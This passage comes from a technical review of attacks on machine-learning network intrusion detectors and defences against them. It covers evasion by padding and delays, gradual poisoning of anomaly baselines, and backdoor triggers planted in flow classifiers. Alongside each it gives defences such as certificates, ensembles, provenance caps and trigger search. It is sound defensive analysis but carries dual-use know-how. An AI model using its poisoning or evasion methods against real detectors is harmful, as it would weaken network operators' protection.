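| Change to the attack | No adversarial training | Small gradient-based changes | Real harmless values | GADoT |
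|---|---|---|---|---|
| Header flag varied | 50.7% | 50.7% | 50.7% | 0.03% |
| Dummy packets added | 34.9% | 14.9% | 3.8% | 0% |
| Flag, length and dummy packets combined | 58.4% | 56.6% | 4.3% | 0% |
| Delays between packets | 61.5% | 31.2% | 16.6% | 1.8% |
| Packets split into fragments | 10.2% | 20.2% | 1.1% | 0% |

Training on small changes did nothing against the varied flag and doubled the misses on fragmented packets. Training on real harmless values worked better but also failed on the flag. Abdelaty and colleagues say this method leaves a gap wherever the attacker uses values missing from the harmless recordings. The GAN produced a wider range of values and closed that gap.

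Precision, the share of alarms that are real, fell from 99.85% to 97.39% on unaltered connection floods, which the researchers describe as a slight drop. That is about 27 false alarms per 1,000 correct ones instead of 1.5. If the test contained as many harmless flows as hostile ones, as the training data did, the false-positive rate rose from about 0.15% to 2.7%. At those rates, the detector would raise about 270,000 false alarms a day instead of 15,000 on the network from the earlier example, which has 10 million flows a day. The detector for web requests showed no such loss.

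The attackers in these tests applied changes chosen in advance. An attacker who can search for the model's remaining weaknesses succeeds much more often. Nasir and colleagues gave such an attacker full access to the model and let it change every feature by up to 0.3 times that feature's usual spread. An ordinary neural network classified 94% of unaltered flows correctly, but only 9% under this attack. Standard adversarial training raised accuracy under attack to 29%, and the researchers' own variant raised it to 33%, both without reducing accuracy on unaltered flows. The attacker still succeeds two times in three, although some of the altered flows may be impossible to send.

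Their variant needs about 18% more computation. It adds a penalty for layers of the network that amplify the attacker's changes, and learns during training how heavily to weigh each layer. But the learned weights ended up at about −19, and a negative weight rewards amplification instead of penalising it. The extra four or five points therefore probably come from other parts of the training.

In *A GAN-Based Framework for Robust DDoS Attack Detection*, Chehayeb, Fahs and colleagues (2026) applied adversarial training to three kinds of model. They used WGAN-GP, the stable type of GAN also used in GADoT, but trained it to imitate attack flows and then replaced some features with values from harmless traffic. In the hardest test, they replaced the nine most informative of 20 features. They also ran the models on traffic from a simulated live network.

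| Detector | Altered attacks caught before training | Altered attacks caught after training | Simulated live attack caught | Normal live traffic flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest (many decision trees combined) | 10% | 97% | 1% | 0% |
| Transformer (the type of network behind language models) | 20% | 80% | 69% | 0% |
| Ensemble of five small neural networks | 5% | 16% | 100% | 100% |

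The random forest had the best result on altered attacks but missed nearly the whole live attack, while the neural ensemble flagged everything. The same generator and replacement rule produced the altered flows for both training and testing, so the improvement partly reflects how well a model learned that rule. Chehayeb and colleagues give no live results from before the training, so the failures may have come from the training or from differences between the simulated network and the dataset. They also describe the live traffic as unlabelled, so the detection rates depend on an assumption about which flows were hostile. Even with these uncertainties, the random forest's 97% is not enough to justify deploying it.

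### Features that are costly to fake

Adversarial training leaves the attacker with the same features to manipulate, but a defender can also choose features that the attacker cannot easily change. In DDoS defence, the obvious candidates are traffic totals at the target, because an attacker cannot send a large flood and keep them normal.

A total does not show which flows to drop, but it changes how much evidence the detector needs against each one. Let b again be the share of flows that are hostile. Let r be how many times more common a flow's features are in attack traffic than in harmless traffic. The odds that the flow is hostile are then

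r · b / (1 − b)

Suppose an attacker disguises a flow so well that r is only 10. In ordinary traffic, with b at one in ten thousand, the odds that the flow is hostile are about 1 to 1,000, and the detector lets it pass. If the traffic total reveals a flood in which nine in ten flows are hostile, the odds for the same flow rise to 90 to 1, and the detector can reasonably block it. A perfect disguise, with r = 1, still works, because the odds are the same for bots and customers. The method also depends on a correct estimate of b. If the detector mistook a surge caused by a sale for an attack, it would block customers on equally weak evidence.

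Removing every feature that an attacker can influence can also remove the evidence a detector needs. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems and Defense Mechanisms*, Zhang, Costa-Pérez and Patras describe Tiki-Taka, the framework for attacking and defending detectors that produced the results on time-based features mentioned earlier. When they left out three features that the attacker's timing changes could affect, their detectors classified more than three quarters of infiltration traffic, in which an intruder operates inside the network, as harmless. Detection rose above 97% when they restored one of the three, the total time between packets travelling back to the sender. An attacker can influence this feature only indirectly, because it depends largely on the target's replies.

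Defenders can also keep the features and restrict the model. In a monotone model, higher values can never lower the score:

if x′ᵢ ≥ xᵢ for every feature i, then s(x′) ≥ s(x)

Attackers can usually add traffic more easily than they can remove it. In the GADoT tests, dummy packets alone got a third of the hostile flows past the original detector. If a model uses only counts and totals, and its score never falls when they rise, adding packets cannot help the attacker. Averages are unsuitable inputs because small filler packets lower the average packet size.

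The anomaly detector from the earlier example is not monotone. The hostile flow had packets of 600 bytes against a normal average of 800, and padding them to 700 lowered its score because the detector treats small packets as unusual. Suppose the detector instead counts only the amount by which a feature exceeds its average. The original flow then scores 4, from its high packet rate alone, and padding no longer lowers the score. Slowing the flow to 65 packets per second still lowers it to 1.5, which is below the 1.8 it reached in the earlier example. A monotone model prevents an attacker from lowering the score by adding traffic, but not by sending less.

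Another drawback of the restriction is that a monotone model cannot treat too little activity as suspicious, so it misses attacks that hold connections open while sending almost nothing. It also gives high scores to legitimate users who send a lot. The guarantee about added traffic holds by design, but finding out how many attacks such a model catches requires tests on real traffic.

A smaller model may also be harder to mislead. In *Exploring the Effect of DNN Depth on Adversarial Attacks*, elShehaby and Matrawy (2025) trained neural networks with one to five hidden layers on the same traffic data. On unaltered flows, all five caught at least 99.9% of attacks. The researchers then shifted each feature by 0.1 on a standardised scale, in the direction that misled the model most. The network with one hidden layer still caught 70% of attacks, compared with 53% for two layers, 29% for three,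 33% for four and none for five.

By contrast, the deeper networks did slightly better under the same attack on images of handwritten digits. elShehaby and Matrawy attribute the difference to the small number of traffic features, 78 compared with 784 pixels per image. With so few inputs, a shallow network gives the attacker little to exploit, and further layers mainly add complexity that an attack can use. Their deeper networks also had wider layers, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of depth from that of size, and it used only one simple attack. But the additional layers did not help on ordinary flows either, so a shallow network is the better default for data like this.

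### Combining several models

Malicious traffic that evades one model may not evade another. Zhang and colleagues combined three neural networks of different types and let a flow pass only if all three classified it as harmless. One attack method evaded the individual models 20% to 36% of the time, but evaded the combination only 8.0% of the time.

If the three networks had failed independently, only about 0.20 × 0.35 × 0.36 = 2.5% of the manipulated flows would have got past all of them. The real figure was about three times higher, probably because models trained on the same data share weaknesses and the attacker searched for changes that worked on all three at once. False alarms can also add up, so three detectors that each flag 0.1% of harmless flows can together flag up to 0.3%, or 30,000 a day on the network with 10 million daily flows.

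Multi-stage systems use a second method to check traffic that the first has passed. *Enhancing Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Soltani, Nejadshamsi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which seven classifiers score each flow and an eighth model learns how to combine their outputs. If the result is "harmless", an anomaly detector that uses reconstruction error checks the flow again. The researchers measured the contribution of each part on the public datasets NSL-KDD and UNSW-NB15.

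| Configuration | Detection rate, NSL-KDD | Detection rate, UNSW-NB15 |
|---|---|---|
| Combined classifiers | 72.4% | 86.1% |
| Plus second check | 77.8% | 86.2% |
| Plus adversarial training, no second check | 90.3% | 99.8% |
| All three | 93.0% | 99.97% |

Adversarial training accounts for most of the gain, and the second check adds little to it. Soltani and colleagues set the check's threshold at the 95th percentile of errors on their validation data, so if those data were all harmless, the check alone would flag 5% of harmless flows. On unaltered UNSW-NB15 traffic, the full system scored 73.6 on F1, a measure that combines missed attacks and false alarms. A single nearest-neighbour classifier, which compares a flow with the most similar ones in the training data, scored 81.5. It also did better than the full system on the manipulated traffic from that dataset, without any adversarial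 training.

*AMDS* (Olukola and Rahimi, 2026) describes a system of six models that treats disagreement between them as a sign of manipulation instead of settling it by a vote. The system estimates which family of manipulation it faces, then gives more weight to the models that perform best against that family. Across seven kinds of manipulation, it classified 84.8% of flows correctly, compared with 80.9% for the same models with equal votes and 80.3% for an adversarially trained version. On unaltered flows, accuracy fell from 98.3% to 96.3%.

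Most of the gain came against random noise added to every feature, where accuracy rose from 54.5% to 83.8%. The noise was only a twentieth of each feature's usual spread and was not aimed at the models, yet it nearly halved the plain ensemble's accuracy. This suggests that the models relied on exact values peculiar to the dataset. Against changes calculated from gradients, the system did slightly worse than the plain ensemble. On a second dataset the advantage disappeared, with accuracy of 52.7% compared with 52.9% for the plain ensemble.

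To save time, AMDS accepts clear cases after a quick first check and sends only doubtful flows through the slower calculations. About three quarters of flows skipped those calculations, but the system still slowed from 6,172 to 4,989 flows per second because sorting the flows took longer than the skipped calculations would have. Staging saves time only if the later steps take much longer than the sorting.

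### Checks for manipulation and for probing

Some systems check for signs of manipulation separately from signs of attack. AMDS gives each flow a suspicion score that combines its models' uncertainty, the disagreement between them, and the flow's distance from normal traffic. Olukola and Rahimi set the score's threshold so that a tenth of unmanipulated flows would exceed it. That false-positive rate may be acceptable for choosing which flows to examine further, but not for alerting analysts or blocking traffic.

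An adaptive attacker can try to evade this kind of check along with the main model. Olukola and Rahimi tested two such attacks. Under the stronger one, AMDS kept 94.4% accuracy and the attacker succeeded 4.2% of the time. But the unprotected ensemble scored 95.8% under the same attack. Because the attack barely affected the unprotected system, the test cannot show that the protection works. The suspicion score also flagged only 3.1% of the manipulated flows. Olukola and Rahimi say that the test does not guarantee robustness and that a more sophisticated attacker might succeed.

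Another kind of check detects the many similar flows that a black-box attacker sends while adjusting traffic to evade the detector. Zhang and colleagues store up to 500 recent flows from each source address and use a neural network to reduce each flow to three numbers, so that similar flows lie close together. For every new flow, they calculate the average distance to its 200 nearest neighbours from that address. If the average is very small, they treat the flows as probes and can block the address.

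Four of the five attack methods set off this alarm at the 201st query, the earliest possible with 200 neighbours, and the fifth set it off by the 208th. When the detectors only had to separate hostile from harmless traffic, the check cut the attackers' success rate by another 12.4 percentage points on average, to about 6% or less. Most of the remaining successes needed a single query and were infiltration flows that the detectors already missed without any disguise.

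The check works per address, so it is weak against a botnet. Ten devices could share NetMasquerade's 1,000 or so probes, sending 100 each, and never fill the list of 200 neighbours. A defender could compare flows across all addresses instead, but that takes more computation and finds more harmless flows that look alike. Even a single address can send many similar flows for good reasons, such as when an office shares one address or an app contacts its server every minute. Zhang and colleagues report no false positives, but they measured this on traffic assembled from the same training data they used to set the threshold.

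Defenders can also try to make the attacker's feedback unreliable. The method in *Behavior-Aware and Generalizable Defense Against Black-Box Adversarial Attacks for ML-Based IDS* slightly falsifies the features that an attacker seems to be probing. This may well confuse the attacker, but in all three of the paper's tests it also made the detector miss more attacks. The share of attacks caught fell from 18% to 3% in the test of silent probing, and from 95% to 42% and from 10% to 1% in the other two. The paper nevertheless reports higher accuracy in all three tests. In the test of silent probing, accuracy rose from 85.2% to 89.1%, but a detector that never raised an alarm would have achieved the same accuracy, because 89.1% of the test data consisted of harmless flows.

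### Guarantees against small changes

All the results so far show how a detector did against particular attacks, and the next attack may work better. A robustness certificate is a mathematical guarantee that no change below a certain size can alter the detector's decision about a given flow. The most common way to obtain one is randomised smoothing. The defender makes many copies of a flow's features, adds random noise with standard deviation σ to each copy, classifies them all, and takes the majority answer. If the probability that a noisy copy gets the answer "attack" is at least p, and p is more than half, then that answer holds for every change shorter than

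R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

The length of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared components. Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal distribution function, converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.25, R is 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32 at p = 90% and 0.58 at p = 99%.

The defender can only estimate p from a sample, so must use a cautious lower bound. Even if the detector labels all of 200 noisy copies "attack", the defender can be 99.9% confident only that p is at least 96.6%, which limits R to 0.46. With 10,000 copies, the limit rises to 0.80. The model must run once per copy, so a detector that can score 6,000 flows per second would score only about 30 per second if it used 200 copies of each.

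*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) used 200 copies to compute certificates for a detector based on a language model. In every test, the share of flows with a certificate was lower than the share that withstood an actual attack, by up to 30 percentage points. The researchers take this as a sign that the certificates are conservative, but acknowledge that part of the gap arises because the two figures count different flows. The attack was also fairly weak, since they had developed it on a substitute model. The share of flows that would withstand the worst small change should lie between the two figures.

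Traffic poses a further difficulty, because a given amount of noise may be trivial for one feature and drown out another. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *BARS*, designed a certification method for traffic analysis around this problem. *BARS* is meant to work with very different features and with many types of model, and it adapts the noise to the model's decision boundary. The effect is easiest to see in a simple case where every feature has its own noise level σᵢ. The guarantee then covers all changes δ for which

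√( Σᵢ (δᵢ / σᵢ)² ) < Φ⁻¹(p)

The more noise a feature can take without affecting the decision, the wider its margin. The certificate therefore covers more changes than it would if the noise for every feature were limited to what the most sensitive one can take.

Even a well-fitted certificate covers only changes up to its limit, and traffic can change a great deal while remaining valid. In the earlier example, slowing the flow and padding its packets moved the two features by 2.5 and 1 times their usual spread, a combined distance of about 2.7. A radius of 0.32 covers about an eighth of that. If an attacker changed all 77 features in one of the AMDS datasets equally, the same radius would cover the change only if each feature moved by less than 0.04 times its usual spread.

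More noise cannot solve this, because no certificate can extend past the nearest flow that the detector must let through. The disguised flow scored 1.8, well within the normal range, so some customers' flows will have the same rate and packet size. If the certificate for the original attack reached the disguised version, the detector would have to flag those customers as well.

Some changes also fit this notion of size poorly. Yan, Liu and colleagues distinguish in *CertTA* between additive changes, such as padding and delays, and discrete ones, such as inserting dummy packets. An inserted packet can shift several features at once, and for a model that reads packets in order, the insertion also moves every later packet back one position. A certificate for small additive changes therefore gives little assurance against insertions, which need their own guarantee. NetMasquerade, which changes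 delays and inserts packets, also succeeded against a certified detector. The guarantee may still have held, because the changes could have gone beyond what it covered.

A certificate also guarantees only that the detector's classification will stay the same, not that it is correct. If a detector already classifies an infiltration flow as harmless, smoothing can certify that incorrect classification.

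### Which protections add up

Two protections strengthen each other when evading one makes it harder to evade the other. For example, an attacker can stay under a limit on each source by adding devices, but this still pushes up the total measured at the target. A monotone model works well with a measure of duration because filler packets cannot lower the model's score, and sending the attack more slowly makes the flow last longer. Probe checks combine well with blocking by address, but mainly against attackers with few addresses.

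Protections overlap more when they examine the same features in similar ways. In Soltani and colleagues' tests on NSL-KDD, the second check added 5.4 percentage points on its own but only 2.7 after adversarial training. Zhang and colleagues found that one protection can even weaken another. Adversarial training made their detectors harder to evade on average, but it raised one attack method's success rate against one of the three networks by 12.5 percentage points, which also weakened the vote. Of the manipulated flows that had passed all three networks before the training, 81.5% still passed afterward.

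Several protections mostly move the weakness elsewhere. If a detector is trained on small changes to traffic, or certified against them, attackers can still make large ones, which take little extra effort when they consist of delays or dummy packets. Removing features that attackers can influence stops them from manipulating those features, but the detector may then miss undisguised attacks. Attackers can get around a limit on probes per address by using more addresses, and botnet owners already have many.

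Adding layers to a detector increases false alarms more reliably than it increases protection. A detector that wrongly flags 2.7% of harmless flows, followed by a check that wrongly flags 5%, could together flag up to 7.7%, or 770,000 flows a day on the network with 10 million. Before adding another layer, a defender therefore has to decide how many false alarms the whole system may raise, and set every threshold so that the total stays within that limit. A layer that caught most disguised attacks in a test that allowed many false alarms may catch few of them once its threshold is set to meet the limit.

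## Corrupting what the detector learns, and protecting it

Outsiders can poison a detector because operators retrain it to keep up with drift, the change in normal behaviour over time. *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2021) gives the example of two recordings made at different times on the same industrial testbed. Normal behaviour had changed so much between them that a detector trained on the older recording became useless. On a network that serves the public, outsiders produce much of the recent activity that the retrained detector learns from.

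Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, liken an outsider's access to the training data to permission to append but not to write. An attacker can add new flows that raise no alarm, but cannot change those already stored. Nobody can check these new flows by hand, because at one flow a minute, a person would need 19 years to label one day's traffic on the network from the earlier examples, which has 10 million flows a day.

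An attacker can use this access to shift an existing baseline gradually, with flows that each look only slightly unusual. The recording from which the detector learns its first baseline may also contain hostile activity that someone planted or mislabelled. A backdoor, by contrast, does not change how the detector treats ordinary traffic. Adversarial training does not address any of these problems, because it relies on correct labels.

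### How far an outsider can shift a baseline

Consider a very simple anomaly detector that stores n flows, uses their average c as the baseline, and flags a new flow x if it lies more than a fixed radius r from that centre:

‖x − c‖ > r

Kloft and Laskov calculated how fast an attacker can move the centre c. The attacker's best strategy is to place each poisoned flow at the edge of the accepted region, in the direction of the attack they want the detector to accept later. Each poisoned flow moves the centre and the boundary slightly towards it, so the next one can lie a little farther out.

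Suppose the detector starts with 1,000 stored flows and never forgets any. The first poisoned flow moves the centre by about r/1,000. The thousandth moves it only half as far, because the average now covers twice as many flows. After k poisoned flows, the centre has moved by about

r · ln(1 + k/1,000)

A shift of three radii therefore takes 1,000 × (e³ − 1), or about 19,000 poisoned flows.

A detector that keeps all its data adapts to drift more and more slowly, so practical systems discard old data. If each new flow replaces an average old one, every poisoned flow moves the centre by the full r/1,000. An attacker who injects k poisoned flows therefore moves the centre by r·k/1,000, which is three radii for 3,000 flows.

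| Shift needed | Poisoned flows if nothing is forgotten | Poisoned flows if each replaces an average old one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18 radii | 197 | 180 |
| 0.5 radii | 649 | 500 |
| 1 radius | 1,718 | 1,000 |
| 3 radii | 19,086 | 3,000 |
| 5 radii | 147,413 | 5,000 |

The hostile flow in the first worked example scored about 4.5 against a threshold of 3, which puts it half a radius outside the boundary. Forgetting makes little difference for an attack that close, but a detector that forgets loses most of its protection against attacks that look very unlike normal traffic.

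Changing which stored flow the detector discards does not solve the problem. The attacker makes much the same steady progress whether the detector discards the oldest flow or a random one. Kloft and Laskov also simulated a detector that discards the stored flow most similar to the new one, which should preserve variety. The centre still moved at a steady rate, and with many features it moved even faster than when each new flow replaced an average one.

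A longer memory slows the attacker down. On the network with 10 million flows a day, a memory of 1,000 flows covers about nine seconds of traffic. If the memory covers a full day instead, a shift of three radii takes 30 million poisoned flows.

All these figures assume that the attacker supplies every new training example. In practice, harmless flows keep pulling the centre back. Let ν be the attacker's share of the new training data and D the shift so far, measured in radii. A poisoned flow pushes the centre outwards by r/n, while a harmless one pulls it back by D·r/n on average. The two effects balance when ν = (1 − ν)·D, so the shift cannot on average exceed

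D = ν / (1 − ν)

An attacker who supplies 5% of the data can move the centre by only about 0.05 radii, however long the attack lasts. Moving it by half a radius requires a third of the data, and moving it by three radii requires three quarters. Only reducing the attacker's share of the data lowers this limit, though a longer memory does delay the shift.

Real attacks may need only a small shift. Kloft and Laskov tested 20 types of attack on web servers, after changing the requests to resemble ordinary ones in everything except the malicious content. The attacks lay 0.06 to 0.18 radii outside the boundary, so an attacker would need to supply between 5.5% and 15.2% of the training data. The calculation held up well in a simulation, where an attack predicted to need 15.2% failed when the attacker supplied 14% of the data and succeeded at 16%.

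An attacker needs a lot of traffic to supply 15% of a busy website's total, but much less on a small service or during a quiet night. In a flood where 90% of flows are hostile, the limit rises to nine radii. A detector should therefore stop learning as soon as traffic totals suggest a flood, even if the individual flows look normal.

The calculation also assumes a fixed radius, but many detectors relearn the typical spread of each feature too, as in the earlier poisoning example. Unusual flows then widen the accepted range and move its centre, so these detectors may be easier to poison than the formula implies.

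### Poisoning over successive retrainings

*Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) examined this problem in a detector for large networks that uses principal component analysis (PCA). PCA finds the few patterns that explain most of the variation in traffic, and the detector flags traffic that does not fit them. Before a flood, an attacker can add small, varying amounts of extra traffic and increase them over successive retrainings. PCA gives large variations a lot of weight, so it gradually includes the attacker's traffic among the normal patterns.

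Rubinstein and colleagues' defence, ANTIDOTE, replaced standard PCA with a version that limits the influence of extreme values. The resulting detector resisted the poisoning and raised far fewer false alarms than the original when both learned from poisoned data.

Kravchik and colleagues showed in 2021 that neural networks have the same weakness. In their scenario, an attacker controls one sensor in a water-treatment plant and wants to make a full tank overflow by reporting a low water level. The detector uses reconstruction error and retrains only on readings that raised no alarm. This rule keeps the planned false reading out of the training data, but it admits readings that are slightly closer to it than normal ones. After each retraining, the detector accepts readings a little closer to the false one.

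The researchers simulated seven attacks based on recordings from a test plant. They usually needed only one or two poisoned samples against a detector that examined two time steps together. Against one that examined 30, four of the attacks took 5 to 32 samples. Each sample is a long stretch of signal, not a single reading, and in many tests on artificial data the attacker needed several times as much poisoned data as original training data. Over such a long period, an operator could notice something unusual, or the plant's own drift could undo the poisoning.

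A detector is harder to poison when it learns from a live plant than from recorded data. In *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors* (2022), Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues used a simulated chemical plant whose controllers reacted to false readings. These reactions could reveal the poisoning through other signals or shut the plant down too early, so the researchers had to train one model to predict the plant's reaction and another to predict shutdowns. They then concealed all four of their planned attacks with 4 to 11 poisoned samples, although in one case the detector still raised alarms just before the shutdown.

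Both studies assume that the attacker knows the detector in detail. When Kravchik and colleagues prepared poisoned data for one type of neural network and used it on another, the attack failed in all 70 configurations. The data still reduced the second network's reconstruction error by a similar amount, so the attack may have needed more poisoned data rather than a different method. Using an unusual model may therefore delay an attacker, but it is not a dependable defence.

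### Attacks in the first "normal" data

A detector that already has a baseline can reject training data that looks very unusual, but one learning its first baseline has nothing to compare the data with. An attack at this stage therefore doesn't need to be gradual. In the centroid example, if 1% of the initial recording lies ten radii from the rest, the centre starts out a tenth of a radius from where it should be.

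Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, tested this kind of contamination on 11 detectors with data from a water-treatment plant. They say attacks can end up in an archive of normal activity through missing labels, incorrect attack times and carelessly merged files. They added recorded attacks to the normal training data in amounts equal to 1%, 3%, 5% and 10% of it, then measured F1, a score that falls with both missed attacks and false alarms.

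| How the detector scores activity | F1 with clean training data | Largest loss in any test |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction of sequences | 0.881 | 0.442 |
| Density of nearby training points | 0.876 | 0.660 |
| Angles to nearby training points | 0.874 | 0.674 |
| Reconstruction of single readings | 0.867 | 0.302 |
| Distance to nearby training points | 0.848 | 0.648 |
| Support vector machine | 0.814 | 0.068 |
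| PCA | 0.813 | 0.045 |
| Histogram of each feature | 0.771 | 0.007 |
| Isolation forest | 0.733 | 0.000 |

At 1% contamination, the angle-based detector's F1 had already fallen from 0.874 to 0.305, and the distance-based detector's from 0.848 to 0.335. Sequence reconstruction, the best method on clean data, lost half its score. These losses occurred even though Ozbek and colleagues reset every detector's threshold on clean, labelled data after the contamination.

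A little contamination can do a lot of damage to the distance-based detector because it compares each reading with its fifth-nearest neighbour in the training data. If that data includes five readings from an attack, the rest of the attack can look normal. Methods that summarise the whole dataset react much less to a few extra points.

The experiment probably exaggerates this difference. The plant recorded its state every second, and for all detectors except sequence reconstruction, the researchers split the readings randomly between training and testing. The contaminated training data could therefore contain a reading from the same attack taken one second before a test reading and nearly identical to it. The results show what happens when an attack already in the training data recurs, but a new attack might benefit much less from the contamination.

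PCA's good result here is consistent with the earlier work on ANTIDOTE, because Ozbek and colleagues mostly chose attack samples at random, whereas Rubinstein and colleagues designed traffic to mislead PCA. A method can tolerate accidental contamination and still be easy to poison deliberately. If an operator cannot be sure that the initial data is clean, PCA or a support vector machine is a sensible choice, although on clean data either one scores about 0.07 lower in F1 than the best detector.

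### Backdoors that leave normal results intact

The pattern that activates a backdoor is called its trigger. The model learns to treat the trigger as a sign of harmless traffic, but it can still pass its usual tests because ordinary test data does not contain the trigger.

*Poisoning Network Flow Classifiers* (Severi, Boboila and colleagues, 2023) studies attackers who can add traffic but cannot change labels or any other part of the training. They can send harmless traffic containing the trigger, and the defender then correctly labels it harmless. The method worked against both decision trees and neural networks with as little as 0.1% of the training data poisoned.

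The constraints of real traffic limit which triggers an attacker can use. The detectors in this study combined connections within 30-second windows, and an attacker could add connections but not remove existing ones. The trigger also had to respect the protocols and look inconspicuous. Severi and colleagues acknowledge that such constraints often make poisoning campaigns remarkably difficult in cybersecurity. Their attacker also needs some data similar to the defender's, and can find influential features by querying the detector or using a substitute model.

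In *Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection* (2026), Spelter, Loevenich and colleagues, most of them at the defence company Thales, report creating backdoors by modifying as little as 0.001% of the training data. In a dataset of 10 million flows, that would be 100 flows, compared with 10,000 at Severi and colleagues' lowest rate. Accuracy on ordinary traffic stayed at around 97%.

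How well the headline figure holds depends on the trigger. In the detailed results for password-guessing attacks, the backdoor succeeded 28% of the time at a poisoning rate of 0.001%, 79% at 0.002% and always at 0.005%. Timing features were effective triggers even with very little poison, while packet-rate features needed more when used alone. Combining two packet-rate features brought success close to 100% even at the lowest rate.

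Spelter and colleagues assume that the attacker can modify training data, which requires more access than sending traffic. Their triggers are edits to a table of features, so an outsider might be unable to produce some of them in real traffic. The study is strong evidence that someone with access to the training files can plant a backdoor with very few changes, but it provides less evidence about what a stranger could do from the internet.

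### Limiting what new data can change

An attacker's share of the training data limits how far they can move the baseline, so defenders should control that share. They can record where each training example came from, including its sensor, source address, collection time and who or what labelled it. They can then cap the number of examples from any one source. A source that supplies 1% of the data can move the simple centroid by only 0.01 radii.

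But forty devices in a botnet can supply 40% of the data at 1% each, which is enough for a shift of 0.67 radii. Limits on whole networks or customer accounts are harder to get around than limits on addresses. If the limits fail, the records still let staff find and remove everything that came from a compromised sensor or a mislabelled period.

Robust statistics, such as the median, reduce the influence of each unusual example. Suppose normal flows average 50 packets per second with a spread of 10, and an attacker supplies a tenth of the data at 500 packets per second. The average rises to 95, but the median rises only to about 51. If the attacker instead stays at 80 packets per second, near the edge of the accepted range, the average is 53 and the median is still about 51. The median therefore helps a great deal against extreme values but only modestly against careful poisoning. It gives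 no guarantee once the attacker supplies half of the data.

Another approach is to remove suspicious examples before training. *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection* (Paudice, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2018) found that this works well against poisoned examples optimised to do as much damage as possible, which tend to lie far from genuine data. Examples with realistic features but wrong labels did less damage to an unprotected model but were much harder to filter out.

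Gradual poisoning poses the same difficulty. The attacker chooses flows that the detector already accepts, so a filter that uses the detector's own threshold removes none of them. A stricter filter helps. If the detector accepts flows within r of its centre but learns only from those within r/2, each poisoned flow moves the centre half as far. But the system also stops learning from unusual legitimate flows, and if it recalculates the spread from the remaining flows, the accepted range shrinks with each retraining.

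Defenders can also test a retrained model on a fixed set of trusted examples before using it, and reject it if it misses more attacks or raises more false alarms. An older version of this test, developed for spam filters, measures the effect of each training example separately. Paudice and colleagues note that this requires retraining the model for every example, and that it can overfit when data is scarce. Testing whole updates is more realistic with 10 million flows a day.

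False alarms on trusted traffic can reveal that someone has shifted the baseline. When the baseline's centre moves towards an attack, some harmless flows on the other side fall outside the boundary. Kloft and Laskov propose collecting new data for a period such as 24 hours and measuring the false-positive rate before the detector learns from the data. If the rate exceeds a limit, the system restores a safe baseline and stops updating. In their tests, the normal rate was 0.1%, and a limit of 0.5% avoided unnecessary interruptions.

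This check also prevents a shift from accelerating. Harmless flows that the detector rejects no longer pull the centre back, so an attacker who pushes enough of them out can move it faster. With α as the highest permitted false-positive rate, the limit on the shift becomes

D ≤ (ν + α(1 − ν)) / ((1 − ν)(1 − α))

An attacker who controls 5% of the data can shift the detector by at most 0.058 radii if false positives are limited to 0.5%, compared with 0.053 if the detector never rejects a harmless flow.

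The trusted set must be large enough to show a difference in false-positive rates. Among 10,000 harmless flows, a detector with a false-positive rate of 0.1% raises about 10 false alarms, and one with a rate of 0.5% raises about 50. With only 1,000 flows, the counts are about one and five, and that difference could be chance. Even a large set won't reveal a backdoor unless it contains the trigger.

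A limit on how far each update may move the baseline gives staff time to notice poisoning. At 0.05 radii a day, the half-radius shift in the earlier example takes at least ten days, and a three-radius shift takes 60. But an attacker can move the baseline by exactly the permitted amount each day, so each day's change looks acceptable. Defenders need to keep older baselines and compare the current one with versions from a week, a month and several months ago. They also need to compare results on the trusted tests with those of older versions. If each weekly update is allowed to miss one percentage point more attacks than the last, the detector could miss 20 points more after 20 weeks and still pass every check.

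Kravchik and colleagues also tested changes to the detector itself. Lowering the alarm threshold made poisoning harder, and on the water-plant data they could cut it to a quarter without causing false alarms. Network traffic is usually much less regular, so few operators could do the same. When the detector examined longer sequences, most attacks required more poisoned data. Accuracy fell only slightly, from an F1 of 0.846 for single time steps to between 0.824 and 0.831 for sequences of 10 to 40.

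Two detectors with different sequence lengths were harder to poison together than either was alone. In the tests on artificial signals that Kravchik and colleagues repeated in 2022, the attacker needed 8 poisoned samples to mislead a short-sequence detector, 5 to mislead a long-sequence detector and 62 to mislead both. For a smaller attack, the numbers were 5, 3 and 12. The tests were small and used one poisoning method.

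### Finding and removing a backdoor

If ordinary accuracy cannot reveal a backdoor, defenders have to look for its trigger. Spelter and colleagues change one feature at a time to find the smallest change that makes most hostile flows pass as harmless. This search is not enough, because clean models are also very sensitive to some features. In one test, the poisoned feature ranked only 21st.

They therefore repeat the search on a second model of the same design, trained on a small, trusted dataset. The features whose effects differ most between the two models are the main suspects. In that test, the comparison moved the poisoned feature from 21st to first place. In another, the poisoned feature scored 1.07 and the second-ranked feature scored 0.67.

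The paper calls this separation unambiguous, but its results include an exception. When the researchers poisoned the total delay between packets travelling back to the sender, that feature ranked second, behind the rate of those packets. The method still helps narrow the search from more than 80 features to a few. But all three examples use a trigger in a single feature, and a trigger spread over several could leave a weaker trace in each.

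Once the defenders know the trigger, they can remove training examples that contain it and train a new model. If they no longer have the original data, they can prune the existing model instead. Pruning disables the neurons that respond most strongly to the trigger, one by one, until the backdoor rarely works. The defenders then train the remaining network briefly on clean data to recover lost accuracy.

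In the password-guessing test, pruning reduced the backdoor's success rate to between 1% and 3% at four of the five poisoning levels. At the fifth, 0.005%, the backdoor still succeeded 26% of the time. This was the lowest level at which the backdoor had always worked before pruning. The researchers do not explain why pruning did so much worse there. A defender should therefore test the pruned model with the trigger again, and retrain from clean data if possible. Neither method helps if the search has found the wrong trigger.

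### Telling poisoning from drift

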